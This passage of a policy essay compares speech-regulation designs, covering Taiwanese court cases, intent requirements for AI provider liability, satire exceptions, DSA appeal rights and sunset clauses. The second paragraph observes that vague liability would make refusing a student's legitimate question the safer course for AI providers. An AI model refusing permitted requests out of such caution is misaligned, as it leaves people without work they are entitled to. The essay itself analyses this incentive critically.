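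Laws that require a court order have the best record of stopping weak cases. In 2022 police in Tainan reported three men who had displayed a Chinese flag and a placard beside the statue of a Taiwanese independence activist, arguing that visitors had hurried away in alarm. In 臺灣臺南地方法院's *111年度營秩字第6號*, the judge declined to punish any of them. A ministry that decides its own fines might have reached a different result. A later court ruling cannot always undo the harm from an agency's decision. In 2020 Taiwan's regulator refused to renew the licence of CTi News, a channel friendly to Beijing, citing false reports and poor fact-checking, according to The Future of Free Speech's *List of Relevant Laws Impacting Free Speech (Taiwan) (2015-2022)*. An administrative court ruled against the regulator in 2023, after the channel had been off the air for more than two years.

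Intent requirements matter most to AI companies. A provider that is liable only if it knowingly helps a covert campaign can answer a student who asks for Beijing's best argument for taking Taiwan by force. If it were liable whenever its output might endanger social stability, refusing would be safer. However, an intent requirement may also let a careless provider escape liability, or a professional who hides the evidence of intent.

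A satire exception's usefulness can depend on its wording. California's law on election deepfakes allowed parody only with a disclaimer so large that a judge found it would spoil the joke. The withdrawn Australian bill exempted parody and satire without requiring a disclaimer, which is better for comedians but lets propagandists claim that their content is parody. Identifying satire is harder for the provider of a video generator than for a court, because the provider has the user's request but not the page or caption that would make the joke obvious.

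When a platform removes a user's post, the DSA entitles the user to a statement of reasons, an internal complaint process and access to an independent dispute body. These rights concern content that users supply, so they are poorly suited to refused prompts. A provider could still explain which rule it applied and have a person review the decision to close an account. It could not safely publish how it detects covert campaigns, because a contractor running one would read the explanation too.

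Sunset clauses are easy to add, but routine renewal can easily defeat them. One American bill that ICNL lists would have removed FARA's commercial and lobbying exemptions for agents of six countries, including China and Russia. It would have expired in 2026, so Congress would have had to look at who had registered before extending the change. By contrast, presidents have renewed the national emergency behind the American election sanctions every year since 2018. Renewal would be harder to treat as a formality if it required published figures on whom the authorities had investigated and how many of them a court had cleared.
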